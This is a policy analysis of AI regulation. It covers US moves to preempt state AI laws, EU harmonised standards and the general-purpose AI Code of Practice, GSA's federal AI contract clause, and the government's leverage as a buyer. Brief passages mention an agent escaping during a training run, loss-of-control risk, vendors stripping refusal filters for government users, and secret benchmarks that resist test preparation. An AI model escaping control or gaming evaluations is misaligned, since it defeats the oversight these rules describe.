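The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national framework. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override such laws. CSIS, whose account runs to June 2026, doesn't report that Congress had done so.

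An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs either Congress or a victory in court. A lawsuit can lead a state to change its law even without a final judgment. Colorado replaced its law 17 days after the court order, although the lawsuit probably wasn't the only cause. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024.

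CSIS argues that Congress should build on the state laws because they all require developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. A federal law on that model would add little to what frontier developers already spend. Illinois's compulsory evaluation would be more vulnerable to being dropped, because the industry has fought that duty elsewhere and it relies less than the other duties do on what developers report about themselves.

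California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal agency bought a model on terms that forbade the developer to publish certain test results, the developer could argue that it no longer had to disclose them in California.

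## Do Europe's harmonised standards cover frontier models?

European Union law gives some standards a more definite legal effect than any of the American laws does. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators have to assume that it meets the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, has ordered AI standards only for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, not for the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. Most of those developers have signed a separate Code of Practice, which carries less legal weight but deals much more directly with dangerous models.

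### How a standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, states many requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify a number. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN, to supply the technical detail.

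The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how the standards are written. The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request identifying the legal requirements the standards should cover. They then give the drafting to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend the meetings to catch drafts that stray from the law, but they don't write the text. Once a draft is ready, national members and other interested parties can comment on it during the enquiry stage. The members normally hold a formal vote before publication.

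A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed it, found that it reflects the Act accurately, and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only the requirements listed there.

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One follows a cited standard on data quality, and the other uses its own method. If an official suspects that both trained their software on biased data, the first company can point to the standard, and the official has to find evidence that the company's data still breaks the law. The second company has to convince the official that its method is good enough. Most companies would probably prefer the first position.

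If the standards bodies reject the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. A company that departs from them has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, which seems to meet one of the conditions, but the EU postponed the duties instead of writing common specifications.

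### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as hiring or law enforcement, and others because they help keep a product such as a medical device safe. The request describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", although the first one finished is a management-system standard.

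The Act classes a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model, not as a high-risk system in itself, and regulates it in a separate chapter. High-risk systems can include a small program that sorts job applications. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", such as one that can break into corporate networks, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

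The high-risk rules still affect frontier developers through their customers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires a company that supplies a model for somebody else's high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. A recruitment company could use that agreement to obtain test results from the developer, but it would have no obvious way to influence the model's training. If a customer turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer normally has to help with compliance, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may convert the system. A clause in a usage policy similarly keeps a chatbot outside Colorado's new law.

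The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI advertise create no presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management the Act requires, so it ordered a new standard.

The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, which leaves room for a standard on frontier models. But the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first.

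There is a case for waiting, because a presumption of conformity is only as good as the standard behind it. If JTC 21 wrote a standard for frontier models that required a hacking test but set no limit on the result, the developer in the worked example could follow it, launch on time and leave the regulator to prove that something was wrong. Without a standard, the developer still has to persuade the regulator that it complies. But waiting gives companies less certainty, and nobody has begun the slow work of writing a better standard.

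### What frontier developers follow instead

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and civil-society groups. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as adequate.

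Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still had to obey the Act, but would have to show compliance another way.

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Much of the first two chapters concerns paperwork, such as keeping a description of the model up to date and sending relevant parts to customers, generally within 14 days of a request. Most of what could affect a model's release is in the safety chapter.

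| Subject | Safety chapter of the Code | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to examine | Four compulsory ones (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation), plus any others the developer identifies | The company decides |
| Testing the model | The developer tests it and, with some exceptions, brings in independent outside evaluators | The company decides how; auditors check the procedure |
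| Going ahead | Only if the risks are acceptable under criteria the developer wrote in advance | Managers approve the remaining risk |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives the safety framework and a report on each model | The company's auditors |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Plan how to meet any reporting duties that already exist |

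In the worked example, the developer would have to test for hacking because cyberattacks are on the compulsory list. It would also have to place the model in a risk tier that it had defined and justified beforehand, then send its reasoning to the AI Office. This resembles the middle course that Ziosi and colleagues recommended for future standards. The developer still writes the criteria, so it could accept a model that succeeds in six attempts out of ten. But the AI Office, which has legal powers, would read the justification and could challenge it.

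The commitment to stop also covers development. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause training, but it had already signed the Code and so remained committed to proceed only when systemic risks were acceptable. How much this constrains the company depends on its criteria for acceptable risk and on whether the AI Office is willing to dispute them.

Some of the safety chapter is closer to ordinary management-system practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the Code's eighth commitment, lists four responsibilities that a developer must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assign roles and provide resources. The Code is more specific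 about the resources, which include staff, money, access to information and the computing power that a safety team needs to test a frontier model properly.

The Code applies during development, but it may not cover a model that never leaves the company. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, which can happen during training. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at set points during development. However, the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. One of its recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, excludes a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model it uses only for AI research qualifies for this exclusion. That argument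 is weaker if the model helps build the next product, because the research may then be essential to something the company sells.

### Three years to write one standard

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards, which the Parliament's briefing gives as April 2025 and August 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
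| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August, which also passes |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft quality-management standard, prEN 18286, goes out for enquiry |
| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management and logging go out for enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the final version, EN 18286; the Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
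| 30 May 2027 | Expected publication of the logging standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is no longer a draft. Its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. EN 18286 covers how companies should organise and document the management of high-risk systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The standard doesn't create a presumption that a system is accurate or robust.

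In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up the rest. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. If the enquiry on a draft went well, members would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. At least one standard is still due to miss the target, since CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the entry for the logging draft, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. Even if the Commission cited the standard immediately, companies would have only about six months to apply it before the first high-risk duties begin.

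The late standards helped to postpone compulsory duties, even though compliance with the standards is optional. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Commission had not cited any standards by then. The Omnibus postponed these duties by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12, and its recitals list the late standards as one of the reasons. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and for which the Code was already available.

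The first citation came 41 months after the Commission's request. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude Opus 4 in May and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, an average of one major release every five months. At that rate, a developer would release about eight models in 41 months. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives an ordinary range of 18 to 36 months for a standard to go from proposal to publication, enough time for roughly four to seven releases.

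How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. A rule requiring independent review of test results would still apply after eight model releases, because it doesn't depend on what the models can do. A list of specific hacking tests would probably be out of date before it was published. The experts who wrote the Code took about ten months and also missed their deadline, but only by a few months. The Commission can update the Code without going back to JTC 21. A sensible division would put slow-changing procedures in a standard and keep tests and thresholds in a document that experts can revise several times a year.

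### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 people writing the standards in JTC 21 worked for companies or consultancies. The ITU, drawing on research from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that in standards work more widely, civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while staff from the largest technology companies put in up to 80 hours a week, presumably a combined total for several people. The ITU concludes that this gives those companies disproportionate influence.

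These figures suggest unequal influence but don't show that it weakened a particular clause. A company employee may argue for a strict rule that rivals would find harder to meet, and "companies" includes buyers of AI as well as sellers. National members, not individual experts, cast the formal votes, but most of the important choices occur during drafting, and people who can attend every meeting have many more chances to shape them. The accelerated procedure could have made this imbalance worse because it gave the late drafts to "already-active" experts, who are disproportionately people whose employers pay for their time.

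CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. They point to a task group on inclusiveness, and to enquiries that remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The one finished standard, EN 18286, offers some support for this. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to it from the beginning. The Commission also funds experts through StandICT.eu, which has paid more than €7 million to over 900 people working on digital standards. That averages less than €8,000 each, enough for some travel and a few weeks of work, whereas a company can assign an engineer for a year.

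The better defence of the companies' presence is that a committee without them would write worse standards. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests they can run and which records already exist. A committee would depend on them even more for frontier models, because few people outside the developers have trained one. The Code is a partial counterexample, since independent experts drafted it and the companies commented. But the companies still had influence, because they could decline to sign, as Meta did, and a text that none of them accepted would have had little effect.

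If companies must help write the standards, outsiders have more reason to want to see how they are written. A complainant took this issue to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, after questioning the Commission about transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. The Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it had the in-house expertise to review the standards it receives, and whether it would replace deficient ones with common specifications. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations don't bind the Commission.

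The dispute so far concerns high-risk systems. Frontier developers would have an even larger stake if the Commission requested a standard for their own models, because they would help write the text that regulators would then have to accept as evidence of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. It can act through the AI Office to demand documents, test a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. That is far more than the training pause in the earlier example would cost, so a developer that expected a fine near the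 maximum would have a financial reason to pause.

There is no well-documented case yet of the Commission using these powers to fine a frontier developer or restrict a model. It may still have acted privately, because requests for information and early discussions with companies are usually confidential. Its public work has been more explanatory, such as the report on risk responsibilities it published on 28 October. It also has a legal reason to start slowly, since providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

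Meanwhile the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. One regulator can therefore examine both a company's model and the chatbot it builds on that model. The Omnibus also sets out powers over these systems, including on-site inspections and making a company's promises legally binding. According to a recital, the Commission should give the Office enough permanent technical staff to enforce the Act within a reasonable time, but the recital doesn't set a budget.

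## What can a federal contract require of a model?

The European Commission can order a developer to make a model safer or take it off the market, whoever its customers are. US agencies have no such general power over AI models, but they can decide which ones to buy and on what terms. In 2025 and 2026 the White House used procurement to address how language models handle facts and politics. The terms companies eventually had to sign were much milder than the White House's original order.

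### From an executive order to a contract

An executive order binds federal agencies but not the companies that supply them, so a developer has to follow a president's instruction only once it is in a contract. OMB, the White House budget office, first writes a memo telling agencies how to carry out the order. Each agency then revises its purchasing policy, and its lawyers write a clause. A contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, puts the clause in the contract.

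President Trump's order on "woke AI" took almost 15 months to result in a final contract clause. He signed it in July 2025, and OMB issued its memo that December, giving agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government to use, published a draft clause in March. The final version took effect on 19 October.

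GSA normally changes its purchasing regulations through a formal process with public comment. It postponed that process and used a class deviation, which lets its buyers depart from the published regulations for a category of purchases. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that buyers may use the new wording immediately and must use it from a set date. The wording stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. GSA created these deviations to shorten its rules, but they can also add wording that an executive order or OMB memo requires.

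### What the order and the memos require

OMB issued two general memos on AI in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency relies on a "high-impact" system, such as one that helps decide who receives a benefit, it must test the system for its intended use and assess its likely effects. The agency needs its supplier's help to do this, so GSA's first draft clause asked contractors for any information an agency needed to complete its impact assessment.

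Under the second memo, M-25-22, which covers buying, agencies should favour AI developed and produced in the United States, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. The law firm Bradley (2026) reads the memo as directing all agencies to adopt requirements similar to GSA's.

Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order, deals more with what a model says to its users than either memo does. It requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) developed according to two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate when an answer is uncertain. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out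 is diversity, equity and inclusion.

A developer could follow these principles by changing how it trains a model, but the order also directed OMB to let suppliers comply in an easier way, by being open about any ideological judgments. For example, they could disclose a model's system prompt or test results. Agencies were to avoid asking for model weights where practicable.

OMB's memo M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, is mostly about disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that suppliers must tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a model, but that the memo doesn't rule out buying any particular one. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the memo's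 principles. Agencies can ask for more, including details of training and bias tests. The memo exempts national security systems, open-source models and models that contractors use only incidentally.

Crowell & Moring calls this the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point, because the government buys so much, but also describes it as relatively limited. The limits seem more important for frontier developers, since they already publish most of the basic documents and could comply without changing a model. The requests for training details would burden them more, because they'd rather keep some of their methods from rivals.

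### GSA's first draft

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had joined the catalogue in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, so the draft directly concerned frontier developers. GSA initially allowed only two weeks for comments, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026), then extended the deadline to 3 April.

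GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft appeared soon after the Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic. The draft would also have barred the AI system from refusing requests based on the supplier's discretionary policies, but GSA added that this did not require retraining a model or altering its weights.

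A developer can make a model refuse requests by putting a filter or an instruction around it, or by training the model itself to refuse. The March draft's most demanding rule on model behaviour would apparently have required suppliers to switch off filters that only their own policies justified, but allowed them to keep refusals learned in training. It therefore would not have required changes to the model itself.

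The rule would also have loosened safeguards. If a government analyst had asked the hacking model from the earlier example to write attack code for a lawful purpose, the developer might have had to remove the filter it added for customers. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from this licence in its next draft.

### What changed after industry objected

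GSA published the second draft on 17 June, took comments until 3 August and held a listening session in July. It issued the final text on 28 September.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Ban on AI systems or components that non-US entities make, develop or control | Contractors maximise their use of LLMs from US-incorporated companies | Similar preference for US systems, with exceptions for some open models |
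| Bias and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral | A truthful, neutral model, with an explicit ban on adding partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or instructions | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
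| Scope | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |

The ban on foreign components could have affected American companies too. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a strict reader might have counted parts of Gemini as foreign. Under the final text, contractors must instead maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States. They don't have to pass requirements about foreign origin or control down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which come without the training code and data. That is a problem for companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, but hardly for the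 leading American developers.

GSA's June wording on bias went further than its March wording. Mondaq (2026) describes it as an express prohibition on introducing partisan bias at any stage, from the choice of training data to the model's standing instructions. No other version came as close to regulating how a developer trains a model. Suppliers had a reasonable objection, because people disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question looks like, and a company could have lost a contract over an answer that many people thought was fair. The final clause drops the prohibition, but the July 2025 order and M-26-04 remain in force, so an agency could still ask for the documents they cover when it places an order.

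The change to the flow-down terms, which a contractor must pass on to its suppliers, affects frontier developers most. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that duties under the June draft ran through the whole supply chain and could reach a developer that had no contract with the government. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes its own models, argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause follows that principle.

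Suppose a software company sells an agency a document tool built on a frontier model, and a cloud provider runs the model on its own servers. The agency's documents pass through the software company and the cloud provider but never reach the model's developer. The June version of the clause would have given the developer duties of its own, but under the final clause it probably has none. The software company must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, even though the developer trained it.

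The clause's duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data while doing work in any of four categories GSA took from the appendix of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework: design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. This gives the framework some contractual force, but only in determining which subcontractors are covered. The clause doesn't require them to carry out the framework's risk assessments.

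Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the final language includes changes some industry groups requested. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* counts more than 75 comments over the summer and traces one new definition to a similar proposal from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. The definition protects records that reveal how the government works, such as the pattern of questions an agency puts to a model. GSA didn't explain each change, so outsiders can't be sure which comments persuaded it, but the definition closely resembles Tillipman's proposal.

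The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, which had been one of industry's main complaints. In June the government could suspend a model until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed performance problems, and now it can suspend one at any time. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found relief among earlier commenters but also continuing worries about how the clause would work in practice.

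### Which duties could change a general model?

The final clause applies when an agency buys an LLM product, such as a chatbot, an agent or a document tool with a built-in model. Its main duties fall into five groups.

| What the duty concerns | What the contractor must do | Could it change the model other customers use? |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | Keep it apart from other customers' data, hold it only in approved places, not train on it without permission, and delete it at the end | Hardly; it only removes a source of training data |
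| Changes to the model | Give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and report within seven days a change that materially weakens safeguards, adds bias or degrades performance | Only if the developer would rather avoid the report |
| Agent steps | Provide summaries of the steps the system records, in the interface and through an audit trail | It could change the product, but not the model |
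| Government testing | Allow automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | Yes, if the supplier fixes a failure by retraining |
| Accuracy | Use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity | Yes, in principle |

The data duties are the most detailed, and they largely end with the contract. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor must then delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including the weights of a fine-tuned model, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. During the contract, only the government may use a custom version of the model. This protects the government, but if an agency paid a developer to make its model more reliable, the developer might not be able to offer the improved version to other customers.

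The duty to report weaker safeguards is more relevant to safety. Suppose a developer relaxes its filter against hacking requests to reduce false alarms. If the change materially weakens the safeguards on the government's version, the contractor must report it within seven days. But the report comes after the change, and the clause gives other customers no right to see it. The agency can suspend the model, while everyone else keeps using it. The March draft also required the report to explain the purpose of the change and how the supplier had evaluated it, which could make a careless manager reconsider.

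A contractor that builds on somebody else's model will struggle to make such reports because it may not know that the developer changed anything. When a developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days from the developer's notice to tell the government, and must use its best efforts to provide the successor. Legal 500 advises contractors to write these duties to share information into their agreements with suppliers. The developer may therefore have to accept them in a private contract even where the clause doesn't apply to it.

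The records of agent steps have a similar limit. They would help an agency find out why an agent had deleted a file, for instance, but they wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during the developer's own training run. MeriTalk reports that a system which searches, reasons or acts in several steps must summarize the steps it records but need not explain the model's internal reasoning. Several developers already show users such summaries. Developers often serve all their customers through the same software interface, so a feature built for the government could easily become available to everyone.

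Government testing looks more powerful. The March draft allowed agencies to use their own benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and to keep the questions secret, which makes the tests harder to prepare for. A supplier that fails might retrain the model, but adjusting only the government's version is usually cheaper. The supplier's financial risk is also limited. If the government terminates an order for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs can't exceed 25 per cent of that order, or $1 million on an order worth $4 million.

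Only the accuracy duty mentions training the LLM. It also requires the contractor to make the model acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. But frontier developers already try to make their models accurate because other customers want accuracy too, and the clause sets no minimum score. An agency could probably show that the developer's efforts were unreasonable only if the developer had neglected accuracy quite badly.

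The clause does give a company's records some legal weight. A contractor must report its own material violations within 72 hours of learning of them, and one that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. As with California's SB 53, though, the threat of liability mainly makes companies report honestly on whether they meet modest duties.

Contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign government requirements, which could create friction with Europe. A developer that changed a model to comply with the EU's AI Act would plausibly have to report it. The requirement doesn't forbid the change, but a developer that sells to both governments might prefer to describe the change as its own choice.

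The clause covers almost no internal deployment. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause does not apply when the contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems. If the developer of the hacking model sold the government an older chatbot and kept the new model for its own engineers, its contract would not cover the new model.

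### Dangerous capabilities and outside audits

The order, the three memos and the accounts of the final clause do not mention any duty on suppliers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons. They also do not mention an independent audit of the developer's safety practices. No well-known general purchasing rule elsewhere in the federal government requires either.

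Some existing rules could be mistaken for a requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, but the test concerns how the agency plans to use the system. An agency that plans to sort benefit claims with a model must check whether it sorts them correctly, not whether it could hack into a bank. Cloud services sold to the government also normally need authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security programme, which typically involves an outside assessor. The assessor checks whether intruders could get into the service, rather than what the model could do to other services.

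In memo M-24-10, issued under President Biden in March 2024, OMB encouraged but did not require agencies buying generative AI to ask for the results of internal or external tests, including adversarial ones. The memo's examples of risk were mostly misleading or unsafe outputs, not weapons. M-25-21 replaced it a year later.

The government could use its testing rights under the GSA clause to look for dangerous capabilities, because the clause lets it assess "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government". But if agencies test the product as government users receive it, as the March draft provided, they will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. Testers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, often get a version with reduced safeguards instead. Agencies would also be testing a product already on sale, so their results would come too late to affect the decision to release it.

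GSA issued the final text a day before six companies promised outside audits in the White House accord. A contract could have made that promise binding on any signatory that wanted to sell to the government. The clause doesn't require an audit, although GSA's formal rulemaking is still to come.

### Changes since October

GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, in an update called Refresh 34. Companies already on the schedule then receive a modification to sign. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) says that they have 60 days to accept it, and that GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that don't. The article was written when GSA expected to use an earlier refresh. If GSA added the clause and sent the modification on 6 November, companies would have until 5 January 2027 to accept. Contracting officers may also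 add the clause to other existing contracts.

The text could change again, because formal rulemaking will bring another round of public comment. GSA had not announced dates for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. Given what happened between March and September, companies have good reason to expect that detailed objections will be worth the effort.

Defence contracts can follow different rules. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, and the GSA clause covers only purchases made through GSA, so the Pentagon can negotiate its own terms when it contracts with a developer directly. Outsiders rarely see these terms. However, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 to require the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and write them into its contracts. The requirements must cover risks such as tampering and theft, including theft of model weights.

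Those requirements cover protecting a model rather than testing what it can do, but they could still affect how a developer works. Of their 2023 White House commitments, companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who stole the commercial version of a model would get most of what the Pentagon had bought, so an effective rule would have to cover the developer's own computers as well as the military's copy.

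## How much leverage does the government have as a buyer?

GSA dropped several of its strictest proposals during 2026 after suppliers objected. A supplier can afford to object, or to walk away, when the government's terms would cost it more than the government's business is worth. Anthropic has disclosed enough about its revenue to allow a rough estimate of when that happens, in its executives' March 2026 court filings and in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public offering.

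### A decision rule

Suppose a developer earns a yearly margin (revenue minus the cost of serving the customer) of M from the government and S from other customers who follow the government's lead because they sell to it, trust its judgement or fear its disapproval. Meeting the government's requirements would cost F a year with a separate government version, or C a year if the developer changed every product. The developer complies if M + S is greater than the smaller of F and C, and it changes its general model only if C is smaller than F.

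C includes lost sales as well as engineering costs. If other customers would welcome the change, C could be zero or negative, and the developer would probably make the change even if no agency asked for it.

Anthropic's executives expected more than $0.5 billion of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to The Standard (2026). Computing costs took up 55 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of that year, The Indian Express (2026) reports. If the other 45 per cent were all margin, M would be $225 million. This estimate is crude because it leaves out salaries, and the computing costs may include training as well as serving customers. S is much harder to estimate. With a placeholder of $100 million for S, M + S is $325 million.

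The cost of delaying a release can be estimated in the same way. If the developer's revenue is running at $65 billion a year and a new model would add 10 per cent, delaying the model for everyone by a month would cost about $540 million in sales, or $240 million in margin. Delaying only the government's copy by a month would cost about $2 million.

The table applies the rule to five possible conditions. Apart from the two delay figures, the costs are guesses.

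| Condition | F | C | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show users a summary of each step an agent takes | $30 million | $5 million | Changes every product |
| Switch off a filter that blocks some lawful requests | $20 million | $600 million | Builds a government version |
| Wait a month for outside tests before release | $2 million | $240 million | Gives the government the model a month late and everyone else the model on time |
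| Keep untested models away from the company's own engineers | Impossible | $200 million | Changes its practice throughout the company |
| Stop training new models for three months | Impossible | $1 billion | Gives up the government's business |

The government gets the filter and the month's wait it asked for, but only in its own copy, and the general model stays the same. Spending ten times as much wouldn't change this, because delaying the agencies' copy would cost about $19 million, still far less than delaying everyone's. The same increase would make the developer comply with the three-month stop, because M + S would rise to $2.35 billion. The size of the government's purchases therefore matters most for conditions that a supplier can't confine to one version. The table includes two such conditions, and the federal purchasing rules described earlier contain neither.

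The rule leaves out motives such as principle, prestige and staff objections. For a company that refuses to build certain weapons tools at any price, F and C are effectively infinite.

### What the government pays

The $0.5 billion that Anthropic expected from the public sector is about 3.6 per cent of its $14 billion annual run rate in February 2026, as given in Booth's *How Anthropic's AI business risk could become existential*. It is about 0.8 per cent of the $65 billion run rate that Reuters, citing one source, reported for the end of July. A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so these percentages compare a forecast for one part of the business with snapshots of the whole and give only a rough range. The executives made their forecast when the company was much smaller, and government orders might have grown with the rest of the business. The public-sector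 run rate had quadrupled between December and January. But in February the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so the forecast is better read as what the company had hoped to earn.

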